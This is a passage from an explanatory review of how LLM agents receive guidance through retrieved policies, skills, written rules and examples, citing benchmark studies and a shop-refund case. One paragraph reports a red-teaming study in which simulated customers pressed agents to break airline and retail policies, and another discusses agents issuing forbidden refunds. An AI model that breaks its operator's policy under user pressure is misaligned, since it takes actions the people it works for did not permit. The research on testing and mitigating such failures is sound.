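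Parlant uses the same basic design. Its *Motivation* describes a customer who wants to return a laptop and asks in the same message about the warranty on replacements. A workflow that routes the message to one step might cover only the return, while Parlant can load the guidelines for both. The company also claims that an agent can have hundreds of guidelines without performing worse, but it gives no measurements there.

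Some actions should happen only once, so checking conditions alone isn't enough. If the shop's guideline is to apologise when a customer reports a fault, the condition stays true for the rest of the conversation, and the agent might apologise in every reply. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (2025) describes how Parlant's matcher avoids this by classifying each action as one-time or continuous and checking whether the agent has already done a one-time action. The matcher reactivates that action only if the condition has become false and then true again, for instance when the customer reports a second broken item. The matcher can still be wrong about any of this. An older Parlant page, *Few-Shots*, describes how developers can add worked examples of correct matching to the matcher's prompt.

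IBM says the extra calls increase the total by about 40%, but in its own example, with five user messages and three tool calls, the total doubles from 8 calls to 16. It also reports a delay of 0.5 to 3 seconds per turn. In Marcovitz's measurements, Parlant's matcher made 36 calls per turn, one for each airline policy, and used about 69,000 tokens.

### Skills that the agent opens itself

With skills, the agent selects the guidance it needs. Each skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a short description of when to use the skill, followed by the instructions. In an approach called progressive disclosure, the harness first puts only the names and descriptions of the installed skills into the context at the start of a session. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the rest of the file, and it can then open other documents or run scripts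 in the folder.

Each description takes up tens of tokens. The instructions are longer. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a median of about 1,200 tokens in a sample of some 767,000 public skills. If the shop had 200 skills with descriptions of 50 tokens, the agent would start with 10,000 tokens of descriptions, compared with about 240,000 if it loaded all the instructions.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define a skill as

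$$S = (C, \pi, T, R)$$

where *C* is the condition under which the skill applies, *π* the procedure, *T* the condition for stopping and *R* the interface through which an agent calls it. In a SKILL.md file, the description does the work of *C*, and the agent evaluates it by reading one or two sentences. A useful procedure with a vague description may therefore stay closed.

### The chain from store to action

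Whichever design a developer chooses, stored guidance affects an action only if four things happen. The right item must exist, the selection must find it, the agent must read it, and the agent must apply it correctly:

$$P(\text{followed}) = P(\text{exists}) \times P(\text{found} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{read} \mid \text{found}) \times P(\text{applied} \mid \text{read})$$

Suppose the shop keeps its policies as skills, and the four probabilities are 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90. These numbers are invented. Each is high, but their product is only 0.73. If the shop instead put every policy in the system prompt, it would no longer need the two middle steps. The agent might apply the right policy less often because it has more to read, say 80% of the time, but the product would still be 0.76. To break even, retrieval would have to raise the last probability from 0.80 to about 0.94. Shortening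 the context is worthwhile only if the model follows the shorter text that much better, or if the savings justify some extra mistakes.

How often a broken chain leads to a mistake depends on what the agent does without guidance. An agent might follow a hint, such as asking what happens when the customer switches the kettle on, 70% of the time without being told. But without a prohibition on refunding gift cards, an agent trained to be helpful might refuse only 10% of the time. If the agent falls back on these habits whenever the chain breaks, it makes a mistake in about 81 of 1,000 conversations where the hint applies, and in about 242 of 1,000 where the prohibition does.

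A missing prohibition is also harder to detect. An agent without instructions for issuing a return label will get stuck and can search for them, but if it has a working refund tool, it has no reason to search for a rule against using it. Marcovitz therefore accepts many irrelevant policies to avoid missing relevant ones, arguing that an extra policy only wastes a few hundred tokens, while a missed one can lead to a forbidden action. The method will still miss some policies because it judges each one separately and can't find one that applies only because another does. It seems safer to keep the few important prohibitions permanently in the system prompt, or enforce them in code, and retrieve the rest.

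### Curated skills in SkillsBench

Li and colleagues measured how much skills help when somebody has already selected good ones. Their benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including science, finance, office work and software, and each task comes with a small set of human-vetted skills. They ran 18 model-harness pairs three times per task with and without the skills, and graded the results with automatic tests.

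With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every configuration improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. By field, the gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points. It was much smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), probably because models already know more of the relevant procedures in those fields. Results also varied by harness, with Claude Opus 4.7 using skills to pass 61.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands.

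Small sets of skills helped more than large ones. The gain was 18.0 points on tasks with one skill, 19.0 with two or three, and 10.1 with four or more. The longest skills helped least, with a gain of only 0.7 points for comprehensive documentation, compared with 19.0 for compact skills and 21.5 for skills of standard length. The tasks with four or more skills were different tasks and may have been harder, so the figures don't prove that removing a skill from a large set would help.

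On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the pass rate, by up to 7.4 points. In the runs the researchers examined, the skill had prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced a better method the agent would have used by default, or directed the agent to a solver it couldn't debug. Skills that the agents wrote for themselves before starting a task lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no skills in the three configurations tested, partly because the agents sometimes failed to find their own skills and partly because some of the content was wrong but stated confidently.

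### Finding skills among 34,000

An agent in ordinary use doesn't receive a hand-picked folder for each task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. They collected 34,198 public skills and let the agent search them. The collection also contained the curated skills in one condition but not in another.

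| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated, agent decides what to load | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Five found by search, curated ones in the collection | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Five found by search, no curated ones | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

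Claude's gain from using skills shrank from 20.0 points to 3.0, and with three runs per task, the remaining gain may be due to chance. The other two models scored slightly lower than they did without skills. Surplus guidance can therefore do harm, at least for weaker models, which may follow unsuitable instructions instead of ignoring them.

Search missed many of the curated skills. The best method, in which Claude reformulated its query and inspected the results, found 65.5% of them among its top five, compared with 47.0% for a single search with the task description. But much of Claude's loss occurred even when it had all the curated skills. When the researchers added irrelevant skills to make five in total, its pass rate fell from 51.2% to 43.5%, and the share of runs in which it opened all the curated skills fell from 49% to 31%. Kimi opened at least one skill in 86% of runs when it had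 the curated ones, but gained nothing from an instruction to load them all, so it seems to have trouble applying them.

Li and colleagues conclude that discovering skills is usually not the bottleneck. The two studies differ less than they seem to, because agents in SkillsBench choose from a few skills that all belong to the task. The studies disagree about how specific those skills are. Li and colleagues required skills to cover a class of problems and rejected those that leaked answers. But Liu and colleagues describe a task about flood days at river gauges whose three skills supply the data interface, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days, which is close to a complete solution. If Liu and colleagues are right, the gain of 16.6 points shows what skills written for almost exactly the task can achieve, and a general library will achieve less.

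Refining the retrieved skills restored part of the loss. In the more effective version, the agent read the task and the skills, attempted a solution, judged the attempt without access to the official tests, and then wrote a new set of skills from what had been useful. With the curated skills in the collection, this raised Claude from 40.1% to 48.2% and Qwen from 26.7% to 30.8%, but lowered Kimi from 33.5% to 26.7%. Without the curated skills, Claude didn't improve and the other two gained only 2 to 3 points. Refinement can combine useful fragments, but it apparently can't supply knowledge that none of the retrieved skills contain.

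Liu and colleagues also used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks designed without skills in mind. Claude passed 57.7% of them without skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills and 65.5% after refinement. Some of the gain from refinement may come from its practice attempt, which the other conditions lacked. Refining each skill beforehand, without knowledge of the task, takes less compute and raised Claude to 63.3% on Terminal-Bench and from 40.1% to 42.0% on SkillsBench.

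### Long requests that need several skills

A single request often contains several jobs, along with background that has nothing to do with any of them. Kang, Cho and Kim (2026), in *SkillRet*, built a test of this from 6,006 public skills and 4,392 synthetic requests, with a median length of about 170 words before a final clean-up. Each request needs between one and three skills. They counted how often a search put all the needed skills among its first ten results:

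| Skills needed | Off-the-shelf encoder | Same encoder after training |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83.8% | 92.1% |
| Two | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| Three | 1.8% | 42.1% |

If the off-the-shelf encoder had found each of three skills independently 83.8% of the time, it would have found all three 59% of the time. It actually found all three only 1.8% of the time, which suggests that one vector represents a mixed request badly, perhaps because it lands between the skills instead of near each of them. An agent that can search several times could use a separate query for each part of the request. This may be one reason repeated search did so much better in the study by Liu and colleagues.

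Training helps the encoder rely more on the few sentences that indicate which skill is needed. When the researchers masked the most important sentence in a request for one skill, the trained encoder's ranking score fell by 29%, compared with 23% for the untrained one.

Better search did not lead to more completed tasks. The researchers connected their trained encoder to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and ran 80 Terminal-Bench tasks five times each. The agent's pass rate was 65.8% with retrieved skills and 65.5% without, while the average cost per run fell from $0.86 to $0.78. The encoder ran once per request and inserted up to three skills in full, so the agent didn't have to choose which to open. The small effect is therefore probably due to the skills themselves or how the agent used them, though a strong agent may also have needed little help with these tasks.

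### The full policy or only the relevant part

Few studies directly test whether an agent follows a policy better when it reads only the relevant part at each turn. The missing experiment would give one agent a policy of ordinary length in full, give another the same policy through retrieval, and count the violations. Three studies come close to this in different ways.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the banking tasks of τ³-bench, is the closest study. The bank's 698 documents contain about 195,000 tokens, and a task requires 18.6 documents on average. With the whole collection in the system prompt, the best models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, passed only about 12% of the 97 tasks. GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% when it could search the documents from a command line instead. Gemini 3 Pro passed only 12.9% to 15.7% with search, depending on the search method.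 The benefit of retrieval thus depended heavily on the model.

Even when given exactly the documents each task required, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only 39.7%, compared with 24.7% at best when it had to search. Perfect search would therefore add 15 points for this model and leave about 60% of the tasks unsolved. One remaining difficulty is working out how the policies depend on one another. For example, the bank rejects a higher credit limit while a dispute is open, so an agent that handles the two requests in the wrong order fails even if it has read both policies. These results come from 2025 models, and results from a collection of this size are weak evidence about a policy of a few thousand tokens, which a model can read in full much more easily.

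In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested agents on shorter airline and retail policies, with simulated customers who wanted something the policy forbade. Repeating the full policy before each of the agent's replies reduced violations, and repeating only the parts that a second model had picked as relevant reduced them further. The gains were modest, and the models were GPT-4o and others of its time. Because the reminders were added to the original policy, the result supports drawing attention to the relevant rules, but not necessarily removing the others.

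In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) withheld the instructions an agent did not yet need, though without using a search to select the relevant ones. They gave four open-weight models written business procedures, either whole in the system prompt or one step at a time from a server that released the next step once the model had reported on the last. Because the server always delivers the right step, the experiment largely isolates the effect of reading less. Across 15,475 trials in 13 areas of business, stepwise delivery raised the share of runs in which the agent called at least half of the expected tools from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%. In one area, a check on business customers, 31–49% of the correct answers under the full prompt came from agents that had run none of the required checks. With stepwise delivery, this share fell to 0–8%.

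The smallest model also gave correct answers while following the procedure 6.5 points more often. The three larger ones lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of plain accuracy, perhaps because they could no longer look ahead or notice a mistake in an earlier step. Under a stricter count that required every expected tool, two of these larger models followed the procedure less often when they received it in steps (84% instead of 87%, and 83% instead of 89%).

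## Examples and written rules tested against each other

The shop could give its agent the refund requirement as three sentences or as two sample dialogues. Testing which works better means changing only the form and keeping the task, the model and the requirement the same. Few studies do this. The most thorough one is about coding agents, whose examples are usually existing code.

### Existing code as an example

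When a programmer asks an agent to extend a project, the existing code acts as a set of unintended examples, because the agent reads it before adding more. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly this code steers four agents over 5,625 trials. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI.

Most trials used a small web application for managing tasks grouped into projects. It had six endpoints, the addresses where a program accepts requests, each in its own file. Three created, updated and listed tasks, and three did the same for projects. The agent had to add an endpoint that returns a single task. The researchers chose six details that can be written in either of two ways. For example, the task's identifier can be returned as the number `1` or the text `"1"`, and the response can be bare or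 wrapped in an outer field called `data`. Hidden tests accepted both versions. Each condition had 15 runs.

In the first stage, the researchers removed all six endpoints to see what the agents did without examples. For each detail, all four agents had the same default, and they chose it in 359 of 360 runs. In the second stage, the researchers restored the endpoints and rewrote some or all of them. When all six used the opposite of the default, the agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 runs. The task description in this stage told the agents to follow the existing code's conventions, so an instruction backed the examples, though the agents still had to work out which ones to follow.

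They relied almost entirely on the nearest ones. The researchers labelled one version of each detail the alternative and varied how many files used it:

| Files using the alternative | Adoption when these were task files | Adoption when these were project files |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 21% | 0% |
| Two of three | 49% | 0% |
| All three | 96% | 4% |

Sonnet followed the task files, but not simply because it overlooked the project files. In all 45 of its runs on identifiers where project files used the alternative, those files were in its context, and Sonnet discussed the conflict in 22 of them. The task files concern the same kind of record as the new endpoint and are also the closest files to it in the project, so the experiment can't separate the effect of relatedness from that of location.

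It also mattered which task file contained the example. On one naming detail, Sonnet adopted the alternative in 11 of 15 runs when the only example was in the file that lists tasks. It never did so when the example was in the file that creates tasks, the file that updates them, or both. For GPT-6 Sol, moving two examples of the identifier format raised adoption from 0 to 15 of 15 runs. Opus showed no detectable effect of placement. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the listing file had so much influence. A likely reason is that listing tasks is similar to fetching one task, so the agent used that file as its template, much as Gupta's agent benefited from the most similar trajectory.

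### A written rule against contrary code

In the third stage, all six endpoints used the opposite of the target version, so nothing in the project supported the target. The task description contained a written rule, a code example, both or neither. For identifiers, the rule began "Serialize task identifiers as strings in the new endpoint", followed by a statement that it took precedence over the existing code. The example was the snippet `"id": str(task.id)`, with no statement of priority. A run succeeded if the code passed the tests and used the target version.

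| Guidance | Sonnet 4.6, identifiers | Sonnet 4.6, wrapper | GPT-6 Sol, identifiers | GPT-6 Sol, wrapper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 60 |
| Rule with priority | 15 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 59 of 60 |
| Code example | 0 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 38 of 60 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 of 60 |

The rule's advantage comes entirely from Sonnet, which succeeded in 30 of 30 runs with the rule and 8 of 30 with the example. GPT-6 Sol did equally well with either. An example can therefore fail badly where a rule works, but the table doesn't show that this is true of agents in general.

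Zhu and colleagues argue that a snippet acts as one more precedent competing with the six in the project, while a stated priority resolves the conflict. This fits Sonnet's results, but the rule differed from the snippet in two ways. It put the requirement into words, and it gave the requirement priority over existing code. Testing a rule without the sentence about priority and a snippet with one would separate these effects. Sonnet might well have followed a snippet introduced by "write it this way, whatever the other files do". The result for the rule and snippet together doesn't help, because the rule alone had failed only once.

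The agent succeeded 60 times out of 60 whether the rule was in the task description or the context file. In four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript, adding a rule to the context file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120. Sonnet 4.6 obeyed McMillan's instruction to add a comment much less often, in two thirds of functions. Zhu's rule may have been harder to forget because it concerned the one piece of code the agent had been asked to write.

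In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), Camassa and Shiller found that repeated contradictory demonstrations can make models stop following a clear instruction and continue the pattern instead. Standard capability benchmarks were poor predictors of which models would do this, so developers can't assume that a model with high benchmark scores will keep following a rule when the conversation contains many examples that contradict it.

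### Worked decompositions against stated principles

An experiment on a different kind of guidance had the opposite result. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes DOLORES, an agent that answers a hard question by writing a short program that splits the question into parts. Suppose the question is which volleyball court in the "City by the Bay" has hosted the most matches that went to a tie-break. The program uses a language model to identify the city, starts a new copy of DOLORES to list the city's courts and further copies to find each court's scores, and then uses ordinary code to pick the court with the most tie-break matches.

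DOLORES learns to write such programs from five to ten worked decompositions per benchmark. The researchers wrote these by talking through invented tasks and translating their reasoning into code. To test how much the examples mattered, they ran the agent on Qwen3-32B without them, and also with a description of the principles behind them in their place: code should do whatever it can, tasks should be divided until a single model call can handle each part, and planning should be done in small pieces too. The table gives scores between 0 and 1.

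| Benchmark | Type of task | Worked decompositions | Principles | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds | Linked facts in a fictional world | 0.345 | 0.036 | 0.041 |
| PhantomWiki | Long chains of family and friends | 0.373 | 0.080 | 0.113 |
| DeepSearchQA | Web research | 0.241 | 0.117 | 0.139 |
| Oolong-real | Counting across very long transcripts | 0.137 | 0.033 | 0.036 |

The agent scored lower with the principles than with no guidance on all four benchmarks, though mostly by a small margin. On DeepSearchQA, the difference was about seven of 316 questions. The stronger finding is that the agent lost 70% of its score on average without its examples, and the principles recovered none of that loss.

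It is less clear what the examples taught. Without them, DOLORES scored below every other agent design that the researchers ran with the same model. On SynthWorlds, for instance, the others scored between 0.169 and 0.281. If DOLORES had lacked only the skill of dividing up problems, it should have done about as well as an agent that doesn't divide them. It may instead have been unable to use its unusual commands properly. The worked decompositions show how to call a model, start another copy of DOLORES and return an answer, and the principles cover none of this. Testing a version with the principles and a short manual for the commands would show how much of the loss came from not knowing the command syntax.

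Some of the apparent contradiction between the studies arises because one tested a specific instruction and the other a vague one. An agent can follow "Serialize task identifiers as strings" without working anything out, but to follow "Divide the task until each part is small enough" it has to work out nearly everything, including what counts as small enough.

### Choosing an option and carrying out a procedure

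The results may differ because rules are better for deciding which of several options applies, while examples are better for showing how to carry out a procedure that is hard to describe. The shop's 30-day limit would then belong in a rule, and the conversation that establishes whether a kettle is faulty would belong in a sample dialogue. Other studies partly support this explanation, with more evidence on choices than on procedures.

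In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They combined two objects in one picture, for example one above the other, and asked which option best described it. When the question named the half to describe, four models chose the object in that half almost every time. Five solved examples that always picked the intended object had little effect or the opposite of the intended effect. Gemma-4-E4B normally chose the top object in 48.9% of pictures, but in only 4.6% after examples that chose the top one.

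Failure to spot the pattern explains only some of this. In another test, the picture showed one object with the name of a different object written across it, and the example answers gave the written name. When asked to explain the examples, the models identified the rule in 74% to 100% of cases, but they followed it in only 3% to 35%. Learning from examples requires a model to infer a rule and then apply it, and these models often failed to apply it. However, they had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The comparison also favoured the instructions, because an automatic search had optimised their wording while the examples were random.

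Strong agents seem to follow a rule about equally well whether it is written down or shown by example. In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 160 tasks with arbitrary rules, such as which letter case to use in a notification. The agent received the rule either as text or as a video in which a person applied it without stating it. Agents given neither succeeded at most 8% of the time. The table shows success on the 110 tasks that involved operating a computer.

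| Agent's model | Rule as text | Rule as video |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6% | 14.5% |

A demonstration guided the two best models' choices as well as a written rule did. GPT-6 Sol's perfect score with Zhu's code snippets also supports this. The advantage of written rules for choosing between options may therefore shrink as models improve, at least when a single demonstration makes the rule clear.

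The other 50 tasks in ICLWorld required a robot to handle objects. Opus 5.5 succeeded at 28% of these tasks with video and 26% with text, a difference of one task, although video should have had a clear advantage because handling objects is hard to describe in words. The videos showed human hands, so they did not show the steps the agent needed to take to control a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of questions about the rules for robot tasks correctly but completed only 20% of those tasks.

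Translation research gives better support for examples. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) revisits a test in which models translated Kalamang, a language absent from their training data, with a grammar book in the context. The researchers separated the book's translated sentences from its explanations of grammar. Adding the explanations to the sentences did not significantly improve translation. The score rose by 0.7 points into Kalamang and fell by 0.3 into English. Removing the sentences lowered the score by up to 8 points. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may use the explanations better.

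An example helps most when it shows the procedure the task requires. In *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026), models answered at least 98.6% of science problems correctly when the context included the derivation for the same problem, though this setup mostly tests copying. With ten full derivations for other problems in the same field, accuracy was between 62.2% and 85.6%. The shop's dialogue about a kettle might therefore help an agent diagnose a toaster, but would probably help less with a late parcel.

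Tone is also hard to capture in a rule. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an agent built on GPT-4o whose system prompt told it not to be overly agreeable, but it still validated what the user had said in 51.7% of its turns. Rules with countable targets, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, did change its behaviour. The study had no version with sample replies, so it can't show that examples would have worked better.

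*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of what examples might add. A complete transcript of another flight made the output of eight of nine models slightly more similar to what a human controller had said. But when a judge model assessed whether the instructions to the pilot were right, there was no reliable improvement. The transcript showed how a controller talks, but it didn't contain the situation that determined the correct instruction.

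Small models may benefit from neither examples nor written rules. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions*, Nishida and Ishiguro (2026) asked a model with 4 billion parameters for descriptions that met three requirements at once. It succeeded 36.0% of the time with a plain request, 31.5% when the prompt spelled out the scoring rules, and 29.4% with two examples. Further training worked much better.

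### What happens inside the model

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models form the same internal representation of a task from examples as from instructions. If models did, the choice between examples and instructions would be mostly a matter of convenience. The researchers used simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another.

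For each task, they first recorded the average output of every head while the model was answering correctly. Next they gave the model prompts that conveyed nothing about the task, such as examples with shuffled answers, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. The heads that most raised the probability of the correct answer were the ones that carried the task. Adding up the averages of the top 20 heads gives a function vector for task *t*:

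$$v_t = \sum_{(l,j)\,\in\,A} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{lj}$$

Here *A* is the set of 20 heads, and $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{lj}$ is the average output of head *j* in layer *l*. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any example or instruction. For example, the model becomes more likely to answer "Cairo" when given only "Egypt".

Earlier researchers had extracted such vectors from examples. Davidson and colleagues also extracted them from instructions, and these raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The two kinds of prompt relied on mostly different attention heads, sharing only 7 of the top 20 in models with 3 billion parameters and 4 in models with 8 billion. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which gives some support to the common practice of combining instructions with examples. For some models, though, adding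 the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from stronger steering rather than extra information.

The models were small and the tasks had very short answers, and another method might find a representation that this one missed. Nobody has shown that the same division exists in a large agent following a refund policy. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) studied a rule closer to a policy, of the form "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". In three open models, activations in the middle layers represented whether the condition was true before later layers selected the answer. Each prompt contained both the rule and eight examples, so the experiment doesn't show which the models used.

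Davidson and colleagues also note that examples work even in base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Researchers used this early on to make base models behave like assistants. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic placed 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before the user's message, and the model continued in the same manner. In 2023, Lin and colleagues reported that three fixed examples and a short system prompt could bring base models close to versions trained to follow instructions. In a 2024 follow-up, Zhao and colleagues found that base models prompted this way still scored lower than fine-tuned ones on an established test of conversation, especially when the base model was more capable. These examples mainly showed the model how an assistant behaves. Today's agents run on models that have already learned this in training, so developers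 can use examples for narrower purposes.

### Anthropic's shorter system prompt

Anthropic cut over 80% of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". The company had found instructions in the system prompt, skills and user requests that contradicted each other. Claude could usually infer what the user wanted, but needed more reasoning to do so.

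Anthropic removed rules that told Claude to "default to writing no comments" and not to create planning documents unless asked. It had needed such rules for earlier models, even though they were wrong for some users, but now leaves these decisions to the model's judgement. It also removed examples of how to use tools, because they confined newer models to a narrow range of approaches, and it recommends clearer tool design instead. In a to-do list tool, for example, a status field that accepts only "pending", "in_progress" or "completed" suggests how to use it. Anthropic moved detailed guidance on code review and verification into skills.

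This is a developer's report on its own product, not a controlled experiment. The post doesn't name the evaluations or give any scores, so a reader can't tell how small a drop in performance they would have detected. Anthropic changed rules, examples, repeated instructions and the placement of guidance, but the post doesn't report the effect of each change separately. The agent can still read some of the text through skills. Tests of whether code works would probably miss many effects of the deleted rules, since a program with too many comments still runs. The report is good evidence that a strong coding agent can work well with a much shorter prompt. It provides little evidence about an agent that must apply a shop's refund policy, because the model can't deduce that policy from general competence.

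Two other accounts agree with parts of it. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) describes agents that read chemical diagrams using Gemini 3.7 Flash. Removing the rules on chemical notation lowered their score by 1.44 points, which was not statistically significant, and swapping the worked example for either of two others made almost no difference. The rules described general conventions of chemical drawing, which the model had probably learned in training. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) describes an example that may have constrained a physics agent, which kept drifting towards scenes in deep space. Its designers suspected that the agent was copying the setting of a single example in the prompt, about two buses in outer space, which they had included to show how to structure a question.

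In the same post, Anthropic still recommends giving Claude existing code, test suites and mock-ups as references, and says that an HTML mock-up of a design generally works better than a description of it. This fits the idea that examples are most useful for things that are hard to describe.

One of the new instructions, "Write code that reads like the surrounding code", turns the user's project into a set of examples. Zhu's agents readily copied the surrounding code, including details they would never have chosen themselves. The instruction saves Anthropic from writing a rule for every project's style, but it also means an agent will tend to repeat bad practices in the existing code. A team that wants new code to differ from the old should say so in writing and state that the new rule takes priority.

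## Conversations unlike the examples

Zhu's agents always had similar code nearby to copy. A customer-service agent will sooner or later get a request that resembles none of its examples, or that resembles one of them in a misleading way. The request can differ from what the designer foresaw in four ways:

| Difference | In the shop | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "My kettle's given up the ghost, what now?" | Recognise a known request |
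| New combination | A refund and a change of address in one message | Follow two known procedures without mixing them up |
| New topic | A customer asks whether the shop recycles old kettles | Act sensibly without guidance, or hand over to a person |
| Familiar surface, different action | A kettle no longer heats after 47 days, but the customer dropped it in the bath | Notice the detail that makes the usual action wrong |

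A request that looks like an earlier one but needs a different action is harder to spot than a new topic, which looks unfamiliar. A similarity search will probably return the earlier example, which misleads the agent.

### How coverage grows with more examples

How many requests a set of examples covers depends on how often each type of situation occurs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the shop's customers bring 10,000 types of situation, and that the *i*-th most common type occurs 1/*i* times as often as the most common one. A few types are then very frequent and thousands are rare, a pattern that statisticians call a long tail. If the developer writes one example for each of the *k* most common types, the covered share of conversations is

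$$C(k) = \frac{H_k}{H_{10000}}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}$$

*H_k* grows roughly like the logarithm of *k*, so every tenfold increase in the number of examples adds about 23 percentage points. The developer may not know which types are most common, and may pick past conversations at random instead. Many of these will be duplicates of common types, so coverage grows more slowly:

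| Examples | One for each of the most common types | Past conversations picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 13% |
| 100 | 53% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 82% |

Suppose that one type in ten involves a refund, whether the type is common or rare. The sentence "Verify the customer's identity before you pay any refund" covers all 1,000 of these types. A set of 1,000 well-chosen examples would include only about 100 of them, and the other 900 refund types would make up about 2.4% of all conversations. Someone would have to write 900 more dialogues to cover those. At 1,000 tokens each, including them all would add 900,000 tokens to the context.

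The result depends heavily on the length of the tail. If frequency fell in proportion to 1/*i*² instead, ten examples would cover 94% of conversations, which might be realistic for a service that does only one thing. The calculation also underrates examples, since an agent that has seen an identity check in two refund dialogues may well apply it to a third kind of refund. It overrates the rule, because it counts every situation the rule addresses as covered, even if the agent then does the wrong thing.

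Showing the agent more examples at once has a drawback too. In *Factors affecting the in-context learning abilities of LLMs for dialogue state tracking*, Hegde, Kesiraju and colleagues (2025) had small models extract details such as a taxi's destination from customers' messages, using similar dialogues as examples. Retrieving more dialogues added more of the details that the new conversation required, but also more irrelevant ones. For one model with 7 billion parameters, going from one example to ten raised the share of extracted details that were correct from 66.5% to 73.2%, but lowered the share of required details that it found by three or four points. Every example came from the same domains as the test conversations, so the experiment doesn't cover new topics.

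### A faulty gift and a change of address

A woman writes that a toaster her brother gave her from the shop arrived 45 days ago and no longer heats. She wants a refund. She also asks the agent to change the address on the order to her own, in case the shop sends a replacement. She has the order number and her brother's email address from the gift receipt. The shop has never decided who may claim a refund for a gift or whether anyone but the buyer may change an order.

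The sample dialogue about the kettle is a close match. It usefully shows the agent asking what happens when the customer switches the appliance on, and recording the fault. But the agent in the sample also asks for an order number and an email address, verifies them and pays. The woman can supply both, so an agent that follows the pattern will verify her brother's identity with details she typed in, then tell her to expect money that may go back to his card. Neither sample dialogue contains a change of address, so the agent has to improvise that part.

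The written instruction covers the timing, since an order past 30 days qualifies if the item is faulty, but it doesn't define "the customer". An agent that takes this to mean the buyer should ask for the brother, while one that takes it to mean whoever is writing may look for an order under the woman's own name and find none. The instruction doesn't mention addresses either.

In the enforced version, the code allows the refund because every condition holds: the identity tool has matched the order number and email address, 45 days have passed, the agent has marked the toaster as faulty, and the amount equals the price. Enforcement is reliable only for conditions that someone thought to write, and the developer wrote no check for the tool that changes addresses. This gap is more serious, because anyone who finds a gift receipt could redirect a parcel.

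Retrieval might do best here, because a shop with several hundred policy entries may have one on gift returns, while a developer with room for only two example dialogues would be unlikely to include one on that topic. But the message mentions a gift, a fault, a refund and an address, and the tests of skill retrieval showed that encoders represent such mixed requests badly. The search could return the entry on gift wrapping and miss the one on addresses. If there is no entry on gift returns, the agent reads the ordinary refund policy and gets no sign that anything is missing.

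Two general sentences would close most of these gaps: "Pay refunds only to the original payment method. Change an order only for the person who placed it." They also cover a neighbour who wants to redirect a parcel, and the developer can enforce both in code if the identity check reliably establishes who is writing. The developer could also add an instruction to hand any request outside the policy to a person. That works only if the agent recognises such requests, and this request looks like an ordinary refund.

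### Instructions under rewording

A general rule helps only if the model follows it however people phrase their requests. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the test of close variants that Kutomanov describes. They produced nine variants of each of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Three variants reworded the prompt, three added a compatible requirement, and three slightly changed the requirement or the task. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed both the original and all nine variants for only 78.4%.

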